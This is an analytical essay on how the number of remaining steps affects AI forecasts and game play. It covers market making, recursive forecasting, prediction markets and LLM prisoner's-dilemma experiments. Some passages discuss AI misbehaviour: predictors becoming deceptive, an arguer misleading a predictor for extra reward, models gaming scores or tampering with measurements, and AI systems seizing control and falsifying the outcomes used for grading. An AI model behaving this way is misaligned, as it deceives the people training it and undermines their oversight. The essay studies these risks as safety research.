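A forecaster can also predict a person's opinion, such as what someone will think of a claim after reading arguments about it. Each argument may change the person's opinion, so the correct forecast can depend on how many arguments remain. This matters for *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020), which suggests training a model to predict what a person would believe after seeing all the relevant information. The proposal aims to get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than their users.

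### How market making works

The method uses two models and a human judge. Hubinger compares the first model to a market maker, which posts prices, and the second to a trader. They are called the predictor and the arguer below. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and states p_t, its probability that the person will answer "yes" at the end.
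2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes an argument intended to change that prediction as much as possible.
3. The program adds the argument to the text, and the predictor makes a new prediction, p_{t+1}.
4. When the rounds stop, the person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

The predictor's loss at each step is a log loss measured against the person's final belief:

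−p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t)

The predictor's expected loss is lowest when p_t equals the average final belief it expects, given the arguments so far. The arguer's reward is |p_{t+1} − p_t|, the size of the change it causes in the prediction. After training, the developers discard the arguer and use the predictor to answer questions.

Hubinger reasons that if no available argument can change an accurate prediction, the prediction should match what the person would think after hearing every argument. The predictor could then give this answer immediately, without showing anyone the arguments.

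The predictions can influence the person's final belief, because the arguer responds to them and the person reads its arguments. Hubinger therefore wants a myopic predictor that doesn't use this influence to make that belief easier to predict.

### When the arguments stop too soon

A commenter on the post asked what would happen with a question that takes people much longer to settle than any question in training. The commenter's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still haven't settled after centuries of thought. The commenter argued that if training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor will learn to give the person's estimate at that point. If the person is still far from a settled view, that estimate may be "essentially random", depending on background beliefs, knowledge and psychology.

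Another example from the thread makes the calculation easy. Someone flips many coins, and the question is how many landed heads. Both models can see every coin, but each argument can show the person only one. The person estimates the total by adding the heads seen so far to half the number of unseen coins. This is reasonable if the arguer picks coins at random, but the person cannot check that.

Suppose 70 of 100 coins are heads. If the arguer shows the heads first, the person has seen ten heads after ten rounds. The person counts half of the other 90 coins as heads, and so estimates 55 heads in total. The table gives the person's final estimate for different orders and numbers of rounds.

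| Rounds before stopping | Heads first | Random order, on average | Tails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 52 | 45 |
| 40 | 70 | 58 | 40 |
| 70 | 85 | 64 | 55 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the heads or the tails are shown first, a predictor given the coins, the order and the number of rounds can forecast the person's estimate exactly. With heads first, it forecasts 55 after 10 rounds, 70 after 40, 85 after 70 and 70 after 100. All four forecasts match the person's belief, but those for 10 and 70 rounds differ from the true number of heads, which is 70. The forecast for 40 rounds matches the true number only by coincidence, because 40 heads plus half of the 60 unseen coins is 70. The order stops mattering only after 100 rounds, when the person has seen every coin.

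The best forecast of a person's final estimate depends on how many arguments remain, even when the evidence seen so far is the same. Suppose the person has seen ten coins, all heads. The best forecast is 55 if no more arguments will follow, 70 if 30 more will, and 85 if 60 more will. The predictor isn't gaming its score by giving different answers, since the number of arguments remaining is part of what defines the forecast. The error is to treat the forecast as a statement about the coins, when it is about what the person will believe.

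An experimenter would have to change the number of rounds to see this dependence, because it would not show up as a drift during training. In a ten-round episode with heads first, an accurate predictor outputs 55 at both the start and the end, because its first prediction already accounts for the arguments to come.

### Stopping when opinions settle

The training procedure in *AI safety via market making* lets the designers stop when the predictions converge, after a chosen number of rounds, or both. The commenter suggested using convergence and discarding questions that take too long, and Hubinger replied that convergence is "definitely the stopping condition that I'm imagining".

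That would fix the ten-round problem if training continued until the person's opinion had settled, but the rule as written checks whether the *predictor's* answers have stopped changing. In the coin example, this can make things worse. Suppose the rounds stop after three equal predictions. A predictor that correctly predicts 70 from the start will stop the rounds after two arguments. With heads shown first, the person has then seen two heads and estimates 51, so training pushes the predictor away from the true answer. A predictor that always predicts 51 also stops after two arguments, and its forecast matches the person's estimate exactly. Designers could avoid this by waiting for the person's estimate to settle, but here that means showing all 100 coins.

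A commenter in the thread objected that if a person can check only the sum of two numbers at a time, adding N numbers would take about N arguments. In AI safety via debate, a related method in which two models argue and a human judges, the transcript would grow only with the logarithm of N. Hubinger answered that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions, so the person would need to check only that the sums of the two halves add up to the claimed total. If the predictor is right about every smaller set, no argument of this form can change its prediction from the correct total, so one round is enough.

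The commenter worried that the person would have to trust answers that nobody had checked. The arguer might support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Arithmetic can avoid such circles if every claim depends only on smaller ones, but the commenter doubted that most questions have an obvious "simpler case". It is hard to see what the simpler case would be for liberal democracy.

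A person's opinion can also settle on a false answer. Another participant, Ofer, described an argument that persuades the person of something false and gets them to ignore every later argument. The predictor's answers would then stop changing, because nothing the arguer added could affect the person's final belief.

### What the predictor learns from short questions

AI safety researchers distinguish *outer* alignment (whether the training objective is what the designers want) from *inner* alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). If training always stops after ten rounds and the model predicts what the person will believe after ten rounds, the model is doing what it was trained to do, so the problem is one of outer alignment. Even a good stopping rule in training does not determine how the predictor will handle harder questions.

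The commenter asked about a less clear case, in which training runs until opinions settle and every training question settles before some round N. A model that predicts the belief at round N would do just as well in training as one that predicts the settled belief. For example, if the training questions involve at most 50 coins, a model that predicts the estimate after 60 rounds will make no mistakes in training. But when asked about the 100 coins with heads first, it will answer 80 instead of 70.

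Hubinger said he would call this an inner alignment failure, because the model isn't optimizing the actual loss function. But he agreed that "the distinction is murky". He also said he couldn't predict what a real model would do with a question that took longer than any in training, because this depends on facts about neural networks that researchers don't know.

When pressed, he guessed that the model would become deceptive if developers just scaled up current methods. If it didn't, he expected it to pursue "some weird proxies" instead of reporting the person's settled view. If the model did report what the person would believe after some number of steps, he guessed that it wouldn't use a fixed cutoff, since a cutoff seemed unlikely to be the simplest rule. He suggested that it might average over "exponentially distributed steps or something".

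Such a model would behave as though the arguments had the same probability of stopping after each round, so it would have no last round to anticipate. Its answers could still be wrong. If the arguments stop after 60 rounds on average, its forecast for the 100 coins with heads first would be about 67.

A model like this would also make errors on short questions. With the same average of 60 rounds, it would answer about 18.4 instead of 20 for twenty coins that all landed heads, because it gives some weight to the rounds ending before the person has seen every coin. Training on settled answers would penalize this error, so the average number of rounds would have to be much larger than the training questions need. Hubinger offered the idea as a guess, and no experiment in the thread tests it.

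### An arguer that plans ahead

The number of rounds can also affect which arguments the person sees. Hubinger notes that his method resembles Katja Grace's earlier idea of paying a liar whenever their information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that this would not work because a liar who planned ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to earn more. Hubinger therefore wants the arguer to maximize only its reward for the current round.

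An example shows how planning makes the arguments depend on k. Suppose the prediction is 50%, and a complete argument would move it to 80%, after which no argument would change it. A misleading argument would move it to 35%, and the complete argument would still move it to 80% afterward. Suppose also that the predictor doesn't anticipate this trick.

In the last round, the complete argument earns 0.30 and the misleading one earns 0.15. With two rounds left, the arguer can earn 0.15 by misleading the predictor and then 0.45 by correcting it, for a total of 0.60. An arguer that maximizes its total reward will mislead the predictor first and give the complete argument last, while one that maximizes only its present reward will give the complete argument immediately, whatever k is.

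Hubinger suspects that this kind of myopia is easier to enforce than myopia limited to a whole episode, because an overseer would only have to detect whether a model plans across several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

However, myopia may not be enough to make the predictor truthful. If an accurate predictor knows which coins the arguer will show, its prediction never changes, and the arguer gets no reward. The arguer does better by choosing coins at random. In a ten-round episode with 70 heads among the 100 coins, each randomly chosen coin would change an accurate forecast of the final estimate by about 0.4 heads on average.

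The commenter who proposed the coin example argued that even an arguer rewarded one round at a time would prefer this strategy, so training might never produce a predictor that states the true number immediately. Hubinger replied that an arguer that is myopic in his sense should take the predictor as given, rather than consider how its own strategy shapes the predictor. He suggested enforcing this with added training constraints, but acknowledged that whether they would work was "still pretty unknown". The commenter guessed that training would not converge to the truth in the coin example, even with unlimited data.

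### Prediction markets with a known last trade

Traders in ordinary prediction markets face a similar incentive to mislead. In a common design called a market scoring rule, traders take turns changing a posted probability. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the amount by which their change improved the score, or pays the amount by which it worsened the score. Because the score is proper, a trader making their final trade does best by moving the posted probability to the one they actually believe, but a trader who will trade again also has to consider how others will respond.

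Suppose two fair coins have been flipped, and people are trading in a market on whether both landed heads. The price starts at 25%. Ann has seen one coin and Ben has seen the other. Ann trades first, then Ben, then Ann again, and each price change is scored with the Brier score. Ann's coin is tails, so she knows the answer is "no".

If she moves the price to 0% immediately, she gains 0.25² = 0.0625. She could instead raise it to 50%, as though she had seen heads. She loses 0.1875 on that trade, but if Ben believes her and his coin is heads, he will raise the price to 100%. She can then move it to 0% and gain 1. Ben's coin has a 50% chance of being heads, so her expected total is 0.3125, five times what she earns by trading honestly. If she could not trade a second time, the bluff would lose her 0.1875.

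Ann can also profit by withholding what she knows. If she leaves the price at 25% and Ben learns nothing from this, he will move it to 50% if he has heads and 0% if he has tails. She can then combine his information with her own. Whether her coin is heads or tails, she can expect to gain 0.125 this way, compared with 0.0625 if she reveals her result at the start.

These figures assume that Ben takes Ann's first trade at face value. Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, analyze markets in which every trader expects the others to behave strategically. They find that when a market uses the log score and has a known number of rounds, honest trading is not an equilibrium if the traders' information is independent, like the two coins. But it is the only equilibrium if their signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, like separate noisy tests for the same disease. A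 known last round therefore gives early traders a reason to bluff or delay in some markets but not in others.

In market making, a misleading argument can change the person's final belief, which is the outcome the predictor has to forecast, whereas Ann's bluff cannot change the coins. If the last round comes before anyone corrects the argument, an accurate predictor will forecast the mistaken belief.

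### Experiments with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of market making with language models. They credit the original proposal to Cameron Holmes, but the Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists Hubinger as the author.

In the experiments, the researchers prompted two copies of the same model. One gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1, and the other wrote a one-sentence argument meant to move that number as far as possible. The first copy then revised its judgment in light of the arguments so far. The researchers compared the accuracy of its first and final judgments on existing test questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The experiments involved no human judge and no training on a person's final belief.

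Results varied considerably between models. The Qwen models' average accuracy rose by about 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the GPT average rose by about 3 points and the Llama average by about 5, but both fell by about 1 point on questions about justice. Both open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five sets of questions.

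Every run ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. This definition of convergence is loose, since judgments of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would meet it even though the model has changed its answer and may still be moving in the same direction. In the coin example, each new coin changes the person's estimate by only half a head out of 100, or 0.005 as a fraction of the coins, so the rule would stop the process after two arguments, at 0.51.

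Gho and colleagues used a fixed limit of ten judgments and a fixed threshold of 0.2, so their results can't show whether either affected the answers. Changing the limit would show how further arguments affect a prompted model's judgment. Testing the commenter's objection would also require training predictors on people's final beliefs after different numbers of rounds, then asking those predictors the same questions.

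## Forecasting distant events after training on near ones

Developers who want to grade a forecast of an election three months away have to wait three months for the result. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how this delay could lead a capable model to give poor long-range forecasts, and proposes a remedy.

### A change of grading at one month

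In Arun's hypothetical example, users ask a model called Requiem in August 2032 about an election in November. Requiem's forecasts are excellent one or two weeks ahead and good a month ahead. The reasoning in its election forecast is unusually polished, but events soon diverge from the forecast, even on intermediate questions that Requiem would normally get right.

Requiem's developers always rewarded it shortly after it answered, so they could use real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. For questions that took longer to resolve, they used a reward model, a second system that rates answers immediately. Requiem therefore learned to answer the shorter-term questions accurately, but on the longer-term ones it learned to give answers that the reward model rated highly.

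Suppose the reward model prefers a confident 85% to a hedged 60%, and the true chance of an event is 60%. Requiem does best by answering 60% if the question resolves in 30 days, but 85% if a nearly identical question resolves in 31 days. The limit on how long the developers can wait for outcomes causes this jump, though the jump isn't horizon dependence in the strict sense, because the two questions differ.

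Arun has not reported measuring such a jump, and training doesn't necessarily produce one. A model that learned to forecast honestly on one-month questions might also forecast honestly on longer ones. The argument mainly concerns *myopic fitness-seekers*, models that care about reward or influence only within a short period of calendar time.

### A chain of one-month forecasts

The proposed remedy replaces the three-month forecast with three forecasts, each of which the developers can grade a month later:

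1. On August 7, they ask the model what it will say on September 7 about its own October 7 forecast of the election.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7, and grade the August answer against this one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and grade the September answer against this one.
4. On November 7, they grade the October answer against the result.

The developers can use the August answer immediately, provided the model expects them to carry out the later steps.

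Backward induction shows why honest forecasts are best. The steps remaining, k, fall from 2 in August to 0 in October. Write q_k for the model's report and p_k for the probability of a win given the evidence at that time. In October, the baseline result applies, so q_0 = p_0. In September, the expected Brier loss is

E[(q_1 − q_0)²] = (q_1 − E[q_0])² + Var(q_0)

The model can't affect the variance, so it should report the expected value of the October forecast. That value is p_1, the honest probability in September, by the martingale property. The same argument gives q_2 = p_2 in August.

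For example, suppose that in August a candidate has a 50% chance of winning. New polls will move the forecast 20 points up or down by September, and another 20 points up or down by October, with equal chance each time. The August forecast of 50% is the average of the two possible September forecasts, 70% and 30%. After good polls in September, the forecast of 70% is the average of the two possible October forecasts, 90% and 50%. The chain's three forecasts have expected losses of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.17, which add up to 0.25, the expected loss on a direct August forecast of the result.

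The argument assumes that the model minimizes only the loss on its present answer. A model that remembers its earlier answers and minimizes the total loss does better by staying close to them, because each new answer is also used to grade the previous one. Working backward from the last answer shows that each answer after the first should move only 1/(k + 2) of the way from the previous answer to the model's current belief, where k is the number of answers still to come. If the model gives three answers as its belief rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, it reports 50%, about 57% and about 73%.

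This is horizon dependence in the strict sense. Given the same previous report and the same belief, the model moves a third of the way from the report to the belief when one more forecast will follow, and half of the way when none will. The chain therefore works for a myopic model but gives a model with longer-term goals a reason to update too slowly.

Arun compares the proposal to temporal-difference learning, the family of bootstrapping methods that trains agents to estimate future reward. With no intermediate reward and no discounting, the update is

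V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The update moves the earlier forecast toward the later one and treats the later one as fixed, so it doesn't reward keeping the later forecast close to the earlier one.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) traces temporal difference learning to Richard Sutton's 1988 observation that successive predictions should be consistent as information arrives. Waiting for final outcomes is slow, and those outcomes can be very noisy. In a simple random-walk experiment in *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015), a method trained on intermediate predictions and one trained on actual outcomes did equally well one step ahead. As the predictions reached further ahead, error fell for the method trained on intermediate predictions and rose for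 the other.

That experiment measured how efficiently a method learns from data. Arun mainly wants to give a model that can already forecast well a reason to do so, and hopes this will work even before any training on the chain.

### How a small bias grows along the chain

A model may also want something besides a good score. Arun considers one that maximizes its expected reward plus a small bonus for higher forecasts. Let the bonus be bq, where q is the report, and let m be the average of whatever the developers will grade the report against. Under the Brier score, the model maximizes

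−(q − m)² + bq

The best report is q = m + b/2, so the last forecast in the chain is b/2 too high. Each earlier forecast is graded against the inflated one after it and adds another b/2. With b = 0.04, each link adds 0.02, and twelve monthly links add 0.24. A direct one-year forecast, graded once against the outcome, would be only 0.02 too high.

Under the log score, the best report satisfies q − m = bq(1 − q). Each link then multiplies the odds by about e^b, which is 1.04 when b = 0.04. Arun says that the bias compounds linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score, which is consistent with this calculation if we measure the bias in odds. The table shows what the model would report for the same b when the honest probability is 50% throughout.

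| Links to the outcome | Report under the Brier score | Report under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% |
| 3 | 56% | 53% |
| 6 | 62% | 56% |
| 12 | 74% | 62% |

Exponential growth distorts the forecast less than linear growth in this example, and the difference is larger for rare events. After twelve links, an honest forecast of 1% becomes 25% under the Brier score but only about 1.6% under the log score. The two scores have different scales, however, so the same b may not represent an equally strong preference under both.

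The table also shows a form of horizon dependence. The Brier-scored forecasts would fall from 74% to 52% over eleven months without any news, because a constant bias passes through fewer links as the end approaches.

Some errors don't grow this way. Arun argues that if the model doesn't know enough about elections, that limitation affects the result only once, however long the chain is. Arun also expects training to correct a compounding bias quickly, because each of the model's forecasts misses the next forecast in the same direction.

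How quickly this happens depends on how much honest forecasts move. If they typically move ten points a month, a drift of two points a month takes about 100 links to reach twice its standard error. Developers would therefore need many questions to correct a bias of this size, because one twelve-link chain wouldn't reliably reveal it.

### What the chain depends on

Developers have to grade the last forecast against the real outcome. If they graded every forecast only against the next one, a model could answer 90% every month and never be penalized.

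*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can resolve without anyone observing the outcome. The market stops with some probability after each report and pays most forecasters according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, so the final forecast can stand in for the truth. This design relies on people who have different information, and copies of one model might more easily settle on the same arbitrary answer.

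Whoever controls the final reward can influence every prediction in the chain. Suppose developers ask for the chance that AI systems will seize control of their company, and the honest answer is 30%. If AI systems that seized control would also control the rewards and record the answer as "no", then the graded outcome is "no" whether or not they seize control. The highest-scoring October prediction is therefore 0%, and by backward induction the highest-scoring August prediction is 0% too.

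Arun recommends using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. Another option is to forecast early warning signs, such as failures in the developers' safety controls, that would appear while people still control the rewards.

Developers can also measure the outcome incorrectly. In one of Arun's examples, they ask a forecaster which auditing technique will best detect dangerous goals in AI systems, and test the techniques on models they have deliberately given such goals. The forecaster has an incentive to recommend whatever works on the test models, even if it would miss real cases.

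Like other published forecasts, those in the chain can be self-fulfilling. Arun imagines AI companies that all speed up because of a shared forecast that their competitors will. This problem is harder to manage if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

The model must also believe that the developers will follow through. If it thinks the question is only a test, it may go back to writing whatever scores well immediately. Arun also warns against training other systems to produce favorable forecasts, because those systems could learn to tamper with the measurements.

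### Rewards that arrive when the event happens

The timing of rewards can distort forecasts even when developers or organizers always grade against the truth. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studies human forecasters who value later rewards less. Many questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so a correct "yes" tends to be rewarded sooner.

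Their example is a best-of-three series that Alice leads 1–0. If each game is even, she has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second game and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, for a total of 75%. Suppose the forecaster values a reward after the second game 1 + r times as much as the same reward after the third. Under the Brier score, the best report is

(0.75 + 0.5r) / (1 + 0.5r)

With r = 0.5, this is 80%. A forecaster who is asked whether Bob will win should report 20% instead of 25%. Giving different forecasts unequal weights is harmless when the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, but here the weight on a single forecast depends on the outcome.

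In an extreme case, a model optimizes only for its score over the next month, and its developers grade a question about the coming year as soon as they know the answer. Within the first month, they can learn that the event has happened but not that it won't happen, so the model scores best by reporting 100%, however unlikely the event is. Arun's chain avoids this by grading each forecast on a fixed date, whether or not the event has happened.

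Hoga and Lehmann tested their theory on data from Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points when questions resolve. They compared 775 questions with a scheduled answer, such as who will control the Senate after an election, with 798 that could resolve "yes" early. In the main analysis, they took 202 active forecasters and compared each person's calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies) on the two kinds of question, adjusting for differences in topic.

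For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on scheduled questions and 36.4% on questions that could resolve early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%. Forecasts tended to be too low on the few questions about whether something would *not* happen, as the theory predicts.

The study is observational, and Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias specific to events without a fixed date could produce a similar difference. They consider this unlikely because of the reversed questions. The results fit the incentive explanation well but don't show that a longer time to resolution makes people less accurate.

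Hoga and Lehmann also explain why measuring such an effect is difficult. For the event with a 2% chance each month, a forecaster correctly gives about 21% over a year. About 6% of such questions will resolve in the first three months, all of them as "yes". If an analyst groups questions by when they actually resolved, the forecaster will seem far too cautious on the early ones and too confident on most of the rest. Grouping questions by their scheduled deadline avoids this error.

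### Language models trained on resolved events

If a model's training text ends in mid-2024, developers can ask it about events from the following months and grade its answers immediately, because the outcomes are already known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. They gave the model only information from before each question's forecast date and used the log score as the reward.

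The trained model was much better at forecasting. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its average calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104.

Each training episode consisted of one forecast, so k was always 0 and the score gave the model no incentive to respond to the steps remaining. Turtel and colleagues trained on events days to several weeks away and mixed these distances within each batch. They didn't train a separate model on only the nearest events or report results by time to resolution. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) expands the dataset to 8,041 questions and compares rewards on the same training questions, so it doesn't vary the training horizon either.

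This approach also separates the time until an event from the time until the reward. Developers could train an older model on questions about events a year away and still reward it immediately, so they would not need a reward model for these questions during training. A myopic fitness-seeker might still notice that a new question has no known answer yet and go back to giving impressive answers.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, come closest to varying the training horizon. They trained two versions of a model to search for news and forecast 1,028 prediction-market events. One version forecast each event on a single date, and the other forecast it on several dates, with a separate Brier reward for each forecast. The second version's Brier score was better by 0.072 on forecasts made more than 14 days before settlement, but by only 0.017 on those made within three days of it.

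The gain could come from greater variety in the training data, since the version with several dates trained on 3,965 different combinations of event and date instead of 1,028. The single dates were spread evenly over the early, middle and late parts of the events, so both versions trained on distant as well as near forecasts. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that training on distant events improves distant forecasts.

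Ye and colleagues also show that a proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the true chance is 60% and the model's answers cluster around 60%, their Brier scores vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives "no" outcomes less weight, and training pushes the model's forecast toward about 69%.

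In their experiments, leaving out this division improved the probabilities and hardly affected how often the most likely answer was correct. Turtel and colleagues also left it out. The distortion doesn't depend on time, but near and distant questions often have different probabilities, so an analyst could mistake the distortion for an effect of time to resolution.

### Accuracy at different distances

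Other researchers have measured how trained models perform at different distances from an event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* warns that comparing raw Brier scores across these distances confuses a model's skill with the difficulty of the forecast, and recommends comparing models with market prices at the same moment.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of new evidence more directly by asking 12 models to forecast 230 events at several dates, with and without tools for searching dated news. With the tools, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's forecasts to 0.606 in the last third. Without them, it stayed near 0.769. Scores also improved about ten times more between dates with the most new evidence than between dates with the least.

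New evidence therefore explains much of the improvement. The flat score without tools also suggests that approaching the end did little by itself, although individual forecasts could have moved without changing the average.

*LEAP* (2026) compares two ways of getting forecasts from a language model 7, 30 and 60 days before events resolve. One combines separate judgments about the evidence, and the other, called Monolithic, tends to put most of the probability on a single answer. Monolithic was more overconfident, and the gap between the methods grew from 13.3 to 23.3 percentage points as the time to resolution increased. The choice of method therefore mattered more for distant events in these tests, but the comparison does not measure the effect of the training horizon.

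Models that forecast numerical series, such as electricity demand, often make long forecasts by predicting a short stretch, treating the prediction as data, and predicting the next stretch. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that predicting longer stretches in fewer steps reduces both calibration error and overconfidence. Errors can therefore build up along a chain of predictions in practice. However, these chains run forward from predicted values, whereas Arun's chain links each forecast to a later one that will have new evidence.

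None of these experiments trained otherwise identical models on questions with different maximum times to resolution and then tested them on the same distant questions. They therefore can't show whether forecasts get worse just beyond the longest time used in training, as they do in the Requiem example.

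## Games with a known last round

Unlike an election forecast, a move in a repeated game gets a response from the other players, but only if another round follows. The number of rounds left can therefore determine whether cooperation is worthwhile.

The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0.

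### How cooperation unravels

Suppose both players know that they will play ten rounds, and each wants the highest total for itself. In the last round, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both should defect whatever has happened before. In the ninth round, both expect mutual defection in the tenth. Cooperating now can't change that, so both should defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have earned.

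This argument makes defection the best move at every k, so players who follow it fully show no horizon dependence. A late switch from cooperation to defection is a sign that a player expects its opponent to return cooperation for a while. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The best reply to it over ten rounds is to cooperate until k = 0 and then defect, for a total of 32. But an opponent who foresees that last defection does better by defecting from k = 1, and a player who foresees that should defect from k = 2.

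### Replacing the last round with a chance of stopping

Now suppose that after every round the match continues with probability δ. Both players follow *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. If both keep cooperating, each expects 3/(1 − δ) from now on. A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

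3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ ½

When δ is ½, one more round follows on average. Cooperation can be stable in that case, but not when both players know that exactly one more round will follow.

Milder threats sustain cooperation only if δ is higher. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat can return to cooperation after a single round of punishment. Over those two rounds, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3 + 3δ, so δ must be at least ⅔ for cooperation to do as well. Random stopping also makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, whatever δ is.

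### Why players often cooperate anyway

The unravelling argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish, reasons backward correctly, and expects the same of its opponent. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that a small doubt about this can sustain cooperation through most of a long game.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability ε that the other player follows grim trigger, and that otherwise the other player always defects. Trying cooperation in the present round costs 1 point if the other player always defects. If the other player follows grim trigger, it gains 2 points for each round still to come. Cooperating is therefore better when

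2kε > 1 − ε

A player with a 5% doubt should cooperate if ten or more rounds will follow and defect if nine or fewer will. The player's belief about the other player is the same in both cases, so this is horizon dependence in the strict sense.

The full model is more favorable to cooperation. A selfish player who defects early reveals that it is not a conditional cooperator, so it has a reason to act like one until the end is near. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the initial probability that a player is a conditional cooperator but not on the length of the game.

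The argument can also fail at its first step, the last round. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of a model always choose alike, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, even at k = 0, so the unravelling never begins. With these payoffs, such an agent would cooperate in the last round if it thought the other player would match its choice with probability above 5/7 (about 71%). This reasoning is invalid in classical game theory, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

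People cooperate in finite games, but less toward the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalyzed earlier experiments in which people played repeated matches of a known length. They found that people began defecting earlier in the match as they gained experience. Backward induction predicts a shift in this direction, but it also predicts that cooperation disappears altogether.

However, people may not be learning from experience to reason backward. *Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022) used a task with no opponent. Subjects decided how much of a dollar to withdraw at a known return and how much to leave invested. They then learned whether the investment's return was high or low, and could replace it with a guaranteed return at least as good as the low one. A subject who thinks ahead knows that the low return will never matter.

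About 60% of subjects nevertheless changed their investment when the low return changed, although they rarely made mistakes at the second step. They showed almost no sign of learning over twenty versions of the problem. No other players were involved, so neither generosity nor doubt about others' motives can explain the failure. Perhaps what people learn from many matches is when opponents tend to defect, which is enough to make them defect a little earlier themselves.

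### Language models told the number of rounds

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) introduced a prompt format that later experimenters have reused. The prompt describes the payoffs in words, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used this format to test 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, which included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt stated that the match would last ten rounds.

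Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, which was the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the tenth round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100% of first rounds and 56.9% of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20% that Affonso gives as typical of people in the last round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

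The Gemini result is good evidence of horizon dependence. The Gemini models played against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and always cooperating, which give no reason for a sudden change between the ninth and tenth rounds. Cooperating until k = 0 and then defecting is also the best reply to a reciprocating opponent. Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation-building in Kreps and colleagues' model.

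The decline in Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation is harder to interpret because it could be ordinary retaliation against opponents that defect, with no response to the approaching end. Over all rounds, the model cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A player with those two rates that ignored how many rounds remained would cooperate 56.9% of the time if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the previous round.

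GPT-5 Nano's behavior matches full backward induction, but a player that considers only the current round would also defect every time. Affonso ran only one trial for each pairing of a frontier model with an opponent in each game, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The last-round difference between 57% and zero is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

### Known lengths compared with random stopping

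A more direct test varies what the players know about when the game will end. Dal Bó ran this test with people in 2005, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated it with six models that are now old: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In some matches, the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds. In others, it gave the probability of another round, set so that the expected number of rounds was the same. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

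| Expected rounds | People, fixed number | People, random stopping | Models, fixed number | Models, random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

People cooperated more under random stopping when the match could continue, and about equally in the two kinds of one-round match. The models also cooperated more under random stopping, but incentives can't be the whole reason. The first row compares two descriptions of the same one-round game, and the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave a 0% chance of continuing as when it said the match would last one round.

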